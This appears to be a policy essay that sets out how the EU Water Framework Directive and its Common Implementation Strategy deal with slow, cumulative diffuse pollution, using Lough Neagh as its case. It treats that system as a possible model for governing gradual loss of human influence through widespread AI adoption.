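# The EU Water Framework Directive and its Common Implementation Strategy as a model for governing slow, cumulative harm from AI

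## Slow harm with many causes, and the law Europe wrote for its waters

The Water Framework Directive is the European Union's main law protecting rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater. Its text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2000/60/EC* (2000), requires every member state to stop its waters from getting worse and to bring them, originally by December 2015, to "good status", a standard of health that the directive defines in detail. Since 2001, a network called the Common Implementation Strategy has brought together national officials and the European Commission, the EU's executive, to work out how to apply the law. Much of the damage they deal with comes from very many small contributions, none of which causes it alone.

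### Lough Neagh

Lough Neagh in Northern Ireland has suffered this kind of damage. It is the largest freshwater lake in the UK and Ireland, supplies more than 40% of Northern Ireland's drinking water and supports Europe's largest commercial eel fishery, according to Engineers Ireland's *Queen's research outlines public health risks of harmful algal blooms*. In May 2023 Ricky Holmes, who swam there regularly, noticed small green globules in the water. In The Irish Times' *‘Absolutely disgusting’* (2026), he describes how the "green glitter" congealed as the weather warmed, and within weeks a sludge lay on the surface and the rocks. Other swimmers developed rashes and lesions, and some residents of Antrim town could smell the lake from half a mile away. The sludge was a bloom of cyanobacteria, commonly called blue-green algae, and it was still troubling the local swimming group a year later.

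A surplus of nutrients, mainly phosphorus, feeds the bacteria. In BBC's *How can Lough Neagh's blue-green algae problem be solved?*, Adam Mellor, a scientist at Northern Ireland's Agri-Food and Biosciences Institute, describes the lake as an "enriched broth". Farmers put phosphorus on their fields in fertiliser and slurry (liquid manure), and rain carries some of it into ditches and streams. Sewage works and household septic tanks add more. Engineers Ireland reports that researchers at Queen's University Belfast found that much of the matting on the shore consisted of bacteria that normally come from livestock faeces or human effluent, which is consistent with pollution from both farms and sewage.

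It is hard to establish how much of the phosphorus comes from each source. The RePhoKUs research project attributed 62% to farming, 24% to wastewater discharges and 12% to septic tanks, but these are high-level estimates for the whole of Northern Ireland, according to DAERA (2025), the region's department for agriculture and the environment. A newer project, NEW Harmonica, gives 61% for farming and 30.3% for wastewater and septic tanks together. FactCheckNI's *Lough Neagh crisis* presents those as figures for the lake itself, but DAERA says the project's simulations cover the catchment of one river, the Blackwater, which is about 1,435 of the roughly 4,450 square kilometres that drain into the lake. In February 2026 the public water company, NI Water, withdrew its claim to a local council that 70% of the phosphorus came from agriculture. In its *Statement on phosphorus contributions to Lough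 Neagh* (2026), the company conceded that it had presented an approximation as a definitive position. All three figures make farming the largest source, but none shows how much a particular farmer's fields put into the lake.

A farm can also add to the phosphorus in a lake without doing anything unusual. Farmers in Northern Ireland spread under the Nutrients Action Programme, a set of general rules that fixes maximum application rates, closed periods when nobody may spread, and when low-emission equipment is required. Irish Farmers Journal's *Farmers in danger of information overload* summarises these rules and argues that the problem built up over many decades of slow release and has no quick fix. Some of the phosphorus may well come from farms that broke the rules, and the estimates do not separate it out. Still, a maximum rate limits what one farmer puts on one field but doesn't limit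 how many fields drain into the same lake. The government had planned a revised programme for the spring of 2025. In September 2026, the Office for Environmental Protection, the public watchdog, was still advising the minister on drafts (*OEP gives DAERA advice on latest Nutrient Action Programme proposals*, 2026).

### Why a permit misses the total

Cumulative degradation is damage that adds up from many contributions, across places or over time, where each contribution is too small to cause it alone. Water specialists distinguish point-source pollution, which comes from an identifiable pipe or plant, such as a factory or a sewage works, from diffuse pollution, which comes from many small, scattered sources, such as fertiliser washing off fields. The line between them is a little blurred, since a septic tank has an outlet but a countryside full of them behaves like a diffuse source. The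 distinction still matters a great deal to regulators, because they can put a meter on a pipe but not on a hillside.

Suppose a lake stays clear as long as no more than 10,000 kg of phosphorus enters it each year, and 500 farms around it lose 30 kg each. The load is 15,000 kg and the lake turns green. An official then reviews the farms one by one and asks whether each farm's 30 kg damages the lake. Without that farm the load would be 14,970 kg and the lake would be just as green, so the answer is no for every farm. The lake's history does not help much either, because the first 333 farms did no visible harm and the 334th, which took the load past the limit, was no different from the others. To clear the lake, every farm would have to come down to 20 kg. Inspecting a single farm cannot produce that number, because somebody has to measure the lake, decide how much phosphorus it can take and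 count the farms.

Regulators have long had two tools that correspond to the two halves of this example, and the *Handbook on the Implementation of EC Environmental Legislation* describes both. An emission limit value is the most that a particular source may discharge. A water quality objective is a minimum condition for the water itself, meant to limit the combined effect of all sources, point and diffuse. If regulators set only emission limits, a lake can die even though every discharger complies. A quality objective alone can show that the lake has failed, but it doesn't require anyone in particular to act.

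### European water law before 2000

The European Community, the EU's predecessor, had tried both tools, in separate laws for separate waters. The first wave, from 1975 to 1980, mostly set quality standards for water used for drinking supplies, bathing, fish or shellfish. Governments had considerable freedom to choose where the standards applied, and according to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Overview of EU policy* (2012), this arguably weakened some of the laws. A stretch of river that no government had listed for any of these uses could fall outside all the standards.

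The Commission and member governments disagreed for years about how to control toxic discharges, most of which came from industry. The Commission and most governments wanted emission limits for a "black list" of the most dangerous substances. The United Kingdom wanted quality objectives for the receiving water, with emission standards set to meet them. A 1976 law allowed both approaches. Later "daughter" directives were to set the limits and objectives for each substance, and a government that chose objectives had to show through monitoring that it was meeting them. Only the UK did so. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy, the parallel systems undoubtedly weakened policy, and governments spent years arguing over which limit was equivalent to which objective. The daughter directives eventually covered some 17 substances. A 1975 draft with limits for pulp and paper mills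 never became law because governments wanted to protect their own mills.

A second wave of laws in the 1990s targeted the sources of pollution. One 1991 directive dealt with urban sewage. Another dealt with nitrate from farming, and required governments to designate vulnerable zones and make farmers there limit nitrogen fertiliser and manure. The nitrate directive came closest to addressing Lough Neagh's problem. The lake's main surplus is phosphorus rather than nitrate, but limits on manure reduce both.

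The main laws that the directive of 2000 found in place were these (the first two digits of each number give the year):

| Directive | What it governed | What happened to it after 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface Water for Drinking (75/440) | Rivers and lakes that supply drinking water | Ended in December 2007 |
| Bathing Water (76/160) | Places where people swim | Continued alongside |
| Dangerous Substances (76/464) | Discharges of listed toxic substances | Ended in December 2013, apart from one article that ended at once |
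| Freshwater Fish (78/659) | Waters that support fish | Ended in December 2013 |
| Shellfish (79/923) | Waters that support shellfish | Ended in December 2013 |
| Groundwater (80/68) | Dangerous substances seeping underground | Ended in December 2013 |
| Drinking Water (80/778) | Water for human consumption | Continued alongside, in a version of 1998 |
| Urban Waste Water (91/271) | Sewage treatment | Continued alongside |
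| Nitrates (91/676) | Nitrate from farms | Continued alongside |

Nobody designed this collection as a whole. In 1988 environment ministers asked for a law on the ecological quality of surface water, meaning the condition of the plants and animals in it. In the mid-1990s the Commission responded with more separate proposals, for drinking water, bathing water and ecological quality. The Council (the member states' ministers) and the European Parliament's environment committee then asked it to rethink the entire policy. CORDIS's *Commission presents strategy for EU water policy* describes the Commission's reply of February 1996. The Commission proposed one framework law to replace several old ones. It would cover quantity as well as quality, and groundwater as well as surface water, with management by river basin instead of administrative borders.

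A river basin is the land whose surface run-off all reaches the sea at a single river mouth. A county can count its own farms, but if the invented lake takes in water from three counties, no county's count covers all the farms that affect it. The directive therefore makes states plan by river basin district, which the current consolidated text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2000/60/EC* (2026), defines as one or more neighbouring basins together with their groundwater and coastal waters. Where a basin crosses a border, so does the district. The European Commission's public overview, *Water Framework Directive*, gives cooperation between neighbouring countries as the reason for this. The Blackwater, for example, flows into Lough Neagh from a catchment that lies partly in the Republic of Ireland. Although Northern Ireland has left the EU with the rest of the UK, the two governments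 announced a joint programme of £49.3 million for Lough Neagh's catchment in June 2026. It will run from 2027 to 2031 and pay for ecological work and action on farms, as 4ni's *Ministers Hail Shared Island Funding For Lough Neagh Water Quality Drive* (2026) reports.

The directive also ended the old quarrel, at least on paper, by making states use both emission controls and quality standards. Under its "combined approach", emission controls apply to every discharge, and if the water still falls short of its quality standard, the state has to tighten them. For the invented lake, this means the limit of 30 kg per farm may have to fall. The directive treats point sources, such as pipes, differently from diffuse sources, such as fields. For point sources liable to pollute, every state must have some form of prior control, such as authorisation or registration. For diffuse sources, it must take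 "measures to prevent or control the input of pollutants", and these controls "may" take the form of authorisation or registration. The Parliament and the Council thus left each government to decide how firmly to regulate its farmers.

### What a framework directive is, and who does what

The two main forms of EU law are regulations, which apply directly to everyone in the Union, and directives, which bind member states to a result but let them choose the legal means. The Water Framework Directive gave each member state until 22 December 2003 to write its own national rules, and its last article names the member states as its only addressees. A Danish farmer who spreads too much slurry therefore breaks Danish rules, not the directive.

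It is a *framework* directive because it sets the aims, definitions and planning routine and leaves much of the detail to further laws, as the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Water Framework Directive* (2022) explains. The EU has since adopted such laws on groundwater (2006) and on concentration limits for pollutants in surface water (2008).

Member states do most of the work. They name an authority for each river basin district, monitor the waters, write a management plan with a programme of measures, renew it every six years, and set penalties for breaking the national rules. The Commission proposes legislation, receives the plans within three months of their publication, and reports every six years on progress across the Union. The European Environment Agency gathers and compares the data and works with the Commission to review Europe's waters, but it cannot inspect farms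 or fine governments. If the Commission believes that a state has failed in its duties, it can take the state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can order the state to comply and fine it if it still does not. The Court also answers questions from national judges about what the directive means, so a dispute over a single dredging permit can settle a point of law for every member state.

Under this arrangement, the government is responsible for the state of a lake, rather than any of the farms around it. The invented official who said no 500 times was right about each farm, but his government would still be in breach if it had no plan for their combined effect.

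### Why look here for lessons about AI

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry about a similar harm. A hospital lets an AI system sort its referrals because the system is quicker and makes fewer mistakes. A ministry lets one summarise letters from citizens. Each decision is sensible, and a regulator who examined it alone would probably approve it. But if enough institutions do the same, people could gradually lose influence over matters they used to settle themselves, along with the skill and judgement they would need to take them back. This process can be called AI-driven erosion, and the argument that it could continue until people have no real say left is known as gradual disempowerment. People disagree about whether any of this is happening. Anyone who takes the possibility seriously, though, faces the official's problem, because assessing one AI system, or one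 decision to use it, will not show the combined effect.

The European water law raises two questions. The first is whether the directive, and the network of officials who apply it, managed a slow harm that no single actor causes. Many waters still fell short of good status at the 2015 deadline, so the answer cannot be a simple yes, and much depends on which parts of the law worked. The second question is whether the law's methods could manage a different harm, the gradual loss of human influence.

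## 2000: what "good status" requires, and by when

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000) sets the objectives for governments, and the long, technical Annex V defines the terms.

### The duties in Article 4

The directive requires governments to bring rivers, lakes and coastal waters to good status by December 2015 and to prevent them from deteriorating. Both duties apply to each water body, the unit that officials assess, which can be a lake, a stretch of river or coast, or a distinct volume of groundwater. The duty to prevent deterioration has no end date and applies whatever the water's present state, so a government can't let a clean lake get worse because it would still be cleaner than its neighbours, or give up on a dirty one.

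The duties for groundwater are similar, but a state must also reverse "any significant and sustained upward trend" in a pollutant that results from human activity, so it may have to act while the water still meets the standard. Under the 2000 text, states without criteria of their own had to begin the reversal by the time the pollutant reached 75% of the quality standard. Article 4 has no such trend rule for phosphorus building up in a lake. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1999)271* (1999), the European Commission accepted the further aim of groundwater almost free of human pollution but preferred not to set a date for it, because groundwater often takes a very long time to recover.

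### What officials look at in a lake

Good status for surface water has an ecological half and a chemical half, and a water body needs both. Ecological status describes how well the ecosystem works. Officials judge it from three groups of "quality elements", which the European Union's consolidated text of May 2026 lists for lakes roughly as follows:

| Group | What officials examine in a lake | What differs elsewhere |
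|---|---|---|
| Biological | Floating algae, other plants, invertebrates on the lake bed, fish and their ages | Coastal waters have no fish test |
| Physical-chemical | Clarity, temperature, oxygen, salinity, acidity, nutrients | Rivers have no clarity test |
| Structural | Inflow and level, how long water stays, depth, bed, shore | In rivers, also whether fish and sediment can pass |

These groups do not carry equal weight. A lake's structure counts directly only in the top class, which requires a nearly natural shore and water level. Below that, the structure only has to be good enough for the plants and animals to reach the values for their class, so a straightened bank matters through its effect on them. Nutrients and oxygen have their own limits, set at levels that should keep the ecosystem working.

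The results place the water in one of five classes, according to how far it departs from undisturbed conditions:

| Class | Colour on the map | Departure of plants and animals from undisturbed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| High | Blue | None, or very minor |
| Good | Green | Slight |
| Moderate | Yellow | Moderate |
| Poor | Orange | Substantial |
| Bad | Red | Severe: large parts of the normal community are missing |

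Annex V is fairly concrete about algae, though "slight" and "moderate" are vague. At good status, blooms may be slightly more frequent and intense than they would be naturally. Persistent summer blooms first appear in the description of moderate status, so a lake that stays green all summer should not count as good.

The scale depends on knowing what undisturbed conditions look like, which is hard to know in much of Europe because it has had farms and towns for a very long time. States first sort their waters into types, so that nobody compares a shallow lowland lake with a deep mountain one. They establish reference conditions for each type, for which they can use a network of surviving high-status sites, or models, including models that work backwards from historical records and the remains of past organisms. Where neither works, they can rely on expert judgement. If an element naturally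 varies too much to give a reliable reference, the state may leave it out for that type of water but must explain why in its plan.

### The ecological quality ratio

States express each biological comparison as an ecological quality ratio, which is the observed value divided by the value in reference conditions. The ratio runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is near-undisturbed.

Every number in this example is invented, including the class boundaries. Suppose a lake of a certain type naturally has 40 kinds of invertebrate on its bed, and samplers find 26. The ratio is 26/40 = 0.65. If the national method draws its boundaries at 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, the lake is good on this element. For algae the fraction is inverted, because pollution increases them. If such a lake naturally contains 5 micrograms per litre of chlorophyll, the green pigment commonly used to measure algae, and this one contains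 10, the ratio is 5/10 = 0.50, which is moderate.

| Element (invented lake) | Undisturbed | Observed | Ratio | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algae, micrograms of chlorophyll per litre | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | Moderate |
| Other plants, species | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | High |
| Invertebrates, kinds | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | Good |
| Fish, species | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | High |

Each country designs its own methods, so a ratio of 0.60 could describe a dirtier lake in one country than in another. The directive deals with this through intercalibration, in which countries apply their methods to shared sites so that "good" means a comparable condition everywhere.

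Under the guidelines in Annex V, officials sample algae every six months and fish and invertebrates every three years, and they survey the shape of the bed and banks every six years. Where the threat is diffuse pollution, they may sample a representative selection of the waters at risk instead of all of them. The class of a particular lake may therefore rest on measurements from similar lakes, and the state's plan has to give the level of confidence in the results.

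### Chemical status and groundwater

Chemical status is a simpler test with only two results. The EU keeps a list of priority substances, pollutants that pose a significant risk across the Union, and sets a maximum concentration for each. A water body that exceeds any of these limits fails, and the map shows it in red whether it is slightly above one limit or far above several. States also set limits for pollutants that cause problems in their own river basins. These pollutants counted towards ecological status until the 2026 amendments moved them to chemical status.

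Groundwater has no ecological status, but it needs good chemical status and a sustainable quantity. Over the long run, people may not take out more than the available resource, which the directive defines as the average yearly recharge minus the flow that connected rivers and wetlands need. For example, if rain adds 100 million cubic metres a year to a hypothetical aquifer and the streams it feeds need 30 million, people can take up to 70 million. A Dutch interim evaluation, available from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, describes six tests that officials apply in practice, and a groundwater body has to pass all of them. Three cover chemistry, water balance and salt intrusion for the whole body, and three protect the surface waters, nature areas and drinking-water wells that depend on it.

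### A softer target for waters that people have rebuilt

Some waters could not return to a natural state without closing a port or flooding a town. Article 4(3) lets a state designate a water body as "heavily modified" if people have substantially changed its physical character and undoing the change would do significant harm to the wider environment or to uses such as shipping, water storage, power generation and flood protection. The state must also show that it can't get the same benefits in a way that is significantly better for the environment, because of technical obstacles or disproportionate costs. It must give its reasons in the plan and review them every six years. The same rules apply to canals and other artificial waters.

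The target for these waters is "good ecological potential". The benchmark is the best condition the water could reach with its dam or dyke still in place, once the state has taken every mitigation measure, particularly those that let fish migrate and spawn. A water has good potential if it falls only slightly short of that benchmark.

The standard is relaxed only to allow for the physical alteration. The chemical requirements still apply in full, and nutrients must stay at levels that let the ecosystem function. For example, a government can cite a dam to explain why salmon no longer reach the upper river, but not to excuse slurry running into the reservoir.

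### One-out-all-out, and the Dutch 87%

Ecological status is the lower of the biological and physical-chemical results, and overall status is the poorer of ecological and chemical status. A water body therefore takes the status of its worst-scoring element, a rule officials call one-out-all-out. The invented lake's four ratios average 0.725, which would rate as good, but the lake is classed as moderate because of its algae.

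The rule has large effects in a country that measures a lot. On 4 December 2026, two Dutch ministers and the EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, issued a joint declaration on meeting the directive's final deadline. According to Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's website, the Netherlands has more than 750 waters that together must meet more than 100,000 objectives, and it currently meets 87% of them.

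A water has about 133 objectives on average and must meet all of them. If it meets each of n objectives with probability p, and the results are independent, it passes them all with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.87 and n = 133, that is about one in 110 million, so the Netherlands should expect no good waters. If p rose to 0.99, only about 26% of waters would pass. For half of them to pass, p would have to reach about 0.995.

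The results are not independent, though, and failures can cluster in ways that raise or lower the number of waters in good status. Excess phosphorus can make one lake fail on nutrients, clarity and algae together, which concentrates failures in fewer waters. If the roughly 13,000 Dutch failures were as concentrated as possible, they would fit into 98 waters and leave about 650 in good status. But a single pollutant can also exceed its limit nearly everywhere. If every water failed on the same one objective and no other, the country would meet more than 99% of its objectives and still have no water in good status.

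The 87% figure is therefore consistent with anywhere from none to about 650 waters being in good status, so the waters have to be counted directly. In late 2024, when the country met about 80% of its objectives, the government told parliament that no surface waters and four of the 23 groundwater bodies were in good status, according to a letter on the Eerste Kamer's site. That count predates the 87% figure. More recently, the Dutch Court of Audit found that 97% of surface waters failed the chemical standards in 2025, according to Gemeente.nu's *Niet minder schadelijke stoffen in water*. Since good status requires meeting both the ecological and chemical standards, at most 3%, or about 22 of the 745 surface waters, could have been in good status that year.

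Pollutants that occur nearly everywhere seem to explain much of this. The Court of Audit studied 15 of the most harmful industrial substances at all 61 measuring points in the large waters that the national government manages. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Concentratie schadelijke industriële stoffen in oppervlaktewater na twaalf jaar amper verbeterd* reports that almost every point exceeded at least one standard and that mercury was over its limit at most of them. The auditors chose these substances for their harmfulness, so they are not a fair sample of all 133 objectives. But under one-out-all-out, a single widespread substance can make many waters fail.

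### Is the rule a good one?

The main argument for the rule is that good results on one measure do not undo damage on another. High oxygen levels do not make mercury less toxic to fish, but an average would let a government offset the mercury with good scores elsewhere. The elements also respond to different kinds of damage. Annex V requires officials to monitor the plants or animals most sensitive to the pressure at hand, which might be algae where the problem is nutrients, or fish where a dam blocks their route. If the dam has wiped out a migrating species, the algae won't show it, and averaging many elements would dilute the result for fish.

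Critics reply that the rule hides progress. Suppose farmers around the invented lake cut their fertiliser and chlorophyll falls from 12 micrograms to 9. The ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.56, but the lake stays yellow on the map. The Dutch share of objectives met rose from about 80% in late 2024 to 83% in early 2026 and then to 87%, while the headline count of good waters could easily have stayed at zero throughout.

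Measurement error makes this worse. Any test can fail a healthy lake because of an unlucky sample. If the chance of that is 5% for each of ten independent elements (invented figures again), a lake that is good on all ten will pass only about 60% of the time. Adding tests can therefore lower a country's score without any change in its water, and make it look worse than a country that tests less.

Wodne Sprawy, a Polish outlet on water policy, used a version of this argument to defend Poland. The Commission's latest assessment of the member states' plans, published in February 2025, showed the ecological and chemical status of Polish surface waters getting worse. Wodne Sprawy blamed this mainly on a "highly restrictive and continually expanding assessment system", in which a water body has to meet criteria on dozens of parameters. It also pointed out that Poland had redrawn and reclassified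 its water bodies between plans, which makes the results hard to compare. Dividing a half-clean river into two water bodies, for example, adds a good one to the country's total, and merging them again removes it.

This is a fair point about the scores, but it does not show that water quality stayed the same. Finding that out requires tracking the concentrations themselves, apart from the changing standards. The Dutch Court of Audit did this for its 15 substances from 2012 to 2024. Cadmium improved at most measuring points, three substances mostly got worse, nine mostly stayed the same, and two had too few measurements to judge. For these pollutants, at least, the pass-or-fail reports did not miss much progress. The comparison did not cover nutrients or fish, where the reports may have missed more.

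My reading of the dispute would be too simple if it treated the choice as one between the rule and an average.

A government can keep the strict overall rating and publish the separate scores beside it. The 2026 amendments explicitly allow maps that show each group of elements and how much it has changed since the last plan.

The overall label that the rule gives a water does not decide every permit. Welingelichte Kringen's *Minister stelt Kamer gerust* reports that in early 2026 Robert Tieman, then the Dutch water minister, told parliament that if a water fails only on zinc, this has no consequences for discharges of copper. He still expected lawsuits over missed objectives. A water that already fails is also protected from further decline, because deterioration means a fall of one class in any single element. The EU's Court of Justice adopted this reading in a case about the river Weser,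 and the 2026 amendments wrote it into the directive. If only the overall class counted, a lake that was already bad on one element could decline on all the others without any legal effect. For an element already in the lowest class, any further decline counts as deterioration.

### The six-year cycle

The six-yearly river basin management plans turn these objectives into measures. Before each plan, the state analyses the district's waters and the human pressures on them, including the economics of water use, and the directive sets a date for every step:

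| Step | First round | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the district | 2004 | 2013 | 2019 | 2025 |
| Draft plan open for comment | 2008 | 2014 | 2020 | 2026 |
| Final plan and programme of measures | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 | 2027 |
| New measures in operation | 2012 | 2018 | 2024 | 2030 |

These are the latest dates the directive allows, and each falls in December. The public has at least six months to comment in writing on a draft. Monitoring had to begin by the end of 2006, in time to inform the first plans. Between plans, if the data suggest that a water body is unlikely to meet its objective, Article 11(5) requires the state to investigate the causes, review the relevant permits and add measures.

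In the first round, governments had until December 2012 to put their measures into operation and three more years to bring their waters to good status. Three years might be enough when the measure is a new treatment plant on a pipe, but it is very short for phosphorus that has built up in the soil over decades. In the preamble, the Parliament and the Council acknowledged this kind of delay at least for groundwater, asking governments to allow for its slow renewal in their timetables. They also let governments phase in measures to spread the cost.

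### The exemptions

They also wrote exemptions into Article 4, which states may use if they meet the conditions:

| Paragraph | What a state may do | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(4) | Extend the deadline | Technical feasibility, disproportionate cost, or natural conditions that slow recovery | Two further plan updates, except for natural conditions |
| 4(5) | Set a less stringent objective | Human activity or natural conditions make the normal objective infeasible or disproportionately expensive | None, but a review every six years |
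| 4(6) | Accept a temporary deterioration | Exceptional or unforeseeable natural events, or accidents | Until the state can reasonably restore the water, with a yearly review |
| 4(7) | Accept a failure or deterioration that a new project causes | New physical changes to a water body or to groundwater levels; new sustainable development, but only for a fall from high to good | None, but a review every six years |

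Each of these exemptions has conditions. A state that extends a deadline must explain why in its plan, list the measures that will bring the water to good status, give a timetable, and prevent further deterioration in the meantime. A state that sets a less stringent objective must show that the activity causing the damage meets needs that no significantly better environmental option could meet at a proportionate cost, and it must still reach the best status possible. Under Article 4(6), a state must take all practicable steps to limit the damage and define in advance, in its plan, which circumstances count as exceptional.

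Article 4(7) can exempt projects such as dams, harbours and dredged channels from the directive's objectives. The state has to mitigate the damage and show that no significantly better environmental option is available. It must also show that the project is of overriding public interest, or that its benefits to health, safety or sustainable development outweigh those of meeting the objectives. Polluters can make little use of the article. Its broad exemption covers only physical changes and groundwater levels, and its exemption for other development allows only a fall from high to good status. Neither would cover a new cluster of farms whose run-off would push a lake from good to moderate.

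All four exemptions also share a condition that an exemption for one water body must not permanently compromise the objectives in other waters of the same district. A state cannot, for example, relax the rules upstream if that would permanently keep a lake downstream from meeting its objectives. In 2026 the EU added two narrower exemptions, for short-lived damage from projects and for moving water or sediment that is already polluted.

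### What is left after 2027

Article 4 allows the 2015 deadline to be extended for at most two plan updates, first to 2021 and then to 2027, though it does not name 2027. The European Commission (2025) treats 2027 as the date by which all EU waters should have good status.

After that, a state can no longer extend a deadline on the grounds that the work is expensive or technically difficult, but it still can where natural conditions prevent recovery in time. Suppose all 500 farms around the invented lake have come down to 20 kg, but mud on the lake bed keeps releasing phosphorus from earlier decades. The government could argue that it has done its part and that the lake needs longer. The argument would be much weaker if the farms were still at 30 kg. However, the directive does not define natural conditions, and this phosphorus came from farm slurry, so only the slowness of its release could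 be called natural.

Governments have until 2039 to comply with the pollutant standards adopted in 2026, with possible extensions to 2045, according to the campaign group EEB's *EU Parliament backs new water pollution rules* (2026). In December 2026 the Dutch province of Noord-Holland was already preparing its approach for 2028 to 2033, as its *Noord-Holland zet extra stappen voor schoon en gezond water* (2026) shows.

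Article 4(5) is probably the widest remaining exemption. It has no final date, and its grounds, infeasibility and disproportionate expense, are close to the ones that expire under Article 4(4). A government that can no longer delay cleaning up a lake on grounds of cost can instead set a lower target for it on much the same grounds. It would have to justify that choice for each specific water body, and again every six years.

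## 2001 to 2009: how the Common Implementation Strategy works

In 2001, Annex V did not give officials enough detail to assess a real lake. It does not give the number of invertebrates that an undisturbed lake of a particular type would contain, or the ratio at which a "slight" departure becomes a moderate one. Governments had to work out such numbers themselves, and the first analysis of each river basin district was due in December 2004.

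The senior national officials in charge of water policy, known as water directors, met informally in Paris on 23 and 24 October 2000, just as the EU was adopting the directive, and agreed that they needed a common approach. They settled the details on 2 May 2001, less than five months after the law entered into force. The EU Water Directors' *Common Implementation Strategy for the Water Framework Directive* (2001) gives four reasons for the common approach: the timetable was "extremely demanding", the text was complex and left room for many different solutions, the science behind Annex V was incomplete, and national administrations were short of staff and money.

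The directors also hoped that a common strategy would reduce the risk of disputes over shared rivers. Galbiati, Zaldivar and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot River Basin Outcome Report*, mention the Neisse, which the Czech Republic, Germany and Poland share. The three countries managed water under different systems, so their data were difficult to compare. If officials upstream class a river as good and their neighbours class the same water as moderate, they cannot agree on whether anyone needs to act.

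This cooperation was new, because governments had traditionally applied EU water law on their own, with little involvement from the Commission. Each government was still responsible for its own waters, and the directors kept institutional and administrative arrangements out of the joint work. For example, the network could advise a country on how to sample a lake, but not on which ministry should be in charge of it.

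### The layers of the network

The network has three official levels, and small drafting groups do much of the writing:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Water directors | The heads of water policy in each country and the Commission; the Commission and the country holding the EU's rotating presidency share the chair | Steer the work and endorse guidance |
| Strategic Co-ordination Group | All member states, with the Commission in the chair; outside organisations may observe | Checks the working groups' results and prepares the directors' meetings |
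| Working groups | National experts and invited outside organisations; a lead country or the Commission usually chairs | Prepare guidance on a subject |
| Drafting groups | A few working group members and other nominated experts | Write the texts and deal with comments |

The directors began with ten working groups and gave most of them a lead country. Sweden led the group on reference conditions in rivers and lakes, Austria led groundwater, and the UK and Germany jointly led the analysis of human pressures. France and the Commission shared economics. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, led the group on intercalibration. Three separate forums, including one on priority substances, advised the Commission on new legislation and reporting. Countries took part voluntarily. The Commission paid for the coordination group, and the countries that led the working groups contributed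 much of the rest.

The work soon became a burden. *Carrying forward the Common Implementation Strategy for the Water Framework Directive* (EU Water Directors, 2003) reports 77 meetings of the working groups and forums between May 2001 and November 2002. Membership of the network's online platform had grown from about 250 to about 700. The directors therefore merged most of the work into four groups, for ecological status, river basin management, groundwater and reporting, and kept the forum on priority substances. They also limited each group to four activities at a time, because they feared that the drafting groups would become a fourth level of working groups.

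The network was still large. About 1,000 people were involved in 2005 and 2006, according to conference slides on the European Water Association's website. The ecological status group, Ecostat, is still at work. In November 2025 Living Rivers Europe, a coalition of environmental organisations, asked the water directors to extend the mandate of a smaller Ecostat team on free-flowing rivers (*LRE Letter to Water Directors meeting November 2025*, 2025).

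Outside organisations have a weaker role than governments. The 2001 strategy allowed them to observe the coordination group and to join working groups where they had relevant expertise, with the details decided case by case. The slides list conservation groups such as WWF and BirdLife alongside COPA (farmers), CEFIC (the chemical industry) and Eurelectric (electricity companies). Countries about to join the EU began as observers in the coordination group. In June 2002 the directors made them equal members at every level, so they could help write guidance that they would have to apply after joining.

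Member states were also equal in that the network worked by consensus. The directors admitted in 2003 that a participant who disagreed with the majority could in effect "veto" a guidance document. Some disagreements were about law or politics rather than science. A recommended best practice could go further than the directive required, and precise guidance could leave a country less room for its own approach. The directors kept the consensus rule and promised to separate technical, legal and political questions more clearly. Critics later argued that the network hid such disagreements without resolving them.

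### One guidance document, from mandate to testing

The REFCOND guidance dealt with the first number missing from Annex V, the reference condition, which describes a lake or river that people have barely disturbed. The 2001 strategy gave the task to the Swedish-led working group, which had to finish early because governments needed reference conditions for their 2004 analyses and for intercalibration.

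The directors wanted the working groups to build on what countries were already doing, produce a first draft within several months and try it out in a pilot river basin before finishing it. The groups missed this timetable because agreeing on common terms, finding out what data existed, consulting widely and working across languages all took longer than the directors had expected. Some of the guidance became more general as a result. In November 2002 the directors had ten guidance documents to discuss at once and approved most of them, but REFCOND, due the following month, was not ready.

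The EU Water Directors finished the *REFCOND Guidance* (2003) in April 2003 by written procedure, which lets them approve a text without meeting. The published version is dated 30 April. In the foreword, they call it a "living document" and promise to decide whether it needs revision after the pilot tests and the first experience of using it. The EU Water Directors (2003) made the same promise in their planning guidance. Testing therefore came after endorsement, although the 2001 strategy had planned the reverse. Basins could still give reasons to revise the guidance, but it was too late for them to shape the version that governments would use first.

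The pilot tests ran through 2003 and 2004 in 15 river basins. The Joint Research Centre's *Summary of Proposals for Pilot River Basins Submitted by Member States* (2002) describes the aim as turning the guidance into something that regional and local authorities would take into account, with concrete examples. The basins varied widely in size and population. The Cecina in Italy covers 900 square kilometres, while the Scheldt, shared by France, Belgium and the Netherlands, covers 37,170. Norway's Suldal basin has about 3,000 inhabitants, and the Marne basin in France has 2.8 million. Local managers applied the guidance and answered questions from the working group leaders, mainly about whether each document met their needs and whether the documents fitted together.

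Galbiati and colleagues report that basin managers found the guidance useful but often too general. Many used it alongside national manuals, which were more specific to their region and written in their own language. Managers also struggled to find pristine sites for their reference conditions. Some wanted the law to define the reference, while others wanted scientists to agree on a technical definition. Managers in all 15 basins said they needed thresholds for deciding when the effect of a pressure becomes serious.

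The same report briefly notes that the basins had raised no major differences of interpretation, and warns that this might change once countries started setting thresholds and reference conditions. Countries can agree on a method more easily before they know which rivers will fail under it. The early consensus is therefore weak evidence that the network could settle the hard questions, and intercalibration is a better test.

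### What legal force the guidance has

Guidance documents are not binding on governments. The directors could suggest sending a text to the directive's formal committee, where national representatives give their opinion on binding measures that the Commission proposes, but that was a separate step.

Officials will find most of the practical instructions on monitoring in the guidance, even though only the directive is law. According to the EWA slides, the directive spends fewer than 10 pages on monitoring, while the guidance takes 165. By September 2003 the network had produced eleven guidance documents and four technical reports, according to the *WFD Newsletter* (2003).

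The guidance can also affect what a government must do. The directive requires countries to compare their biological methods, and the network wrote the instructions for this. The Commission then turns the results into law.

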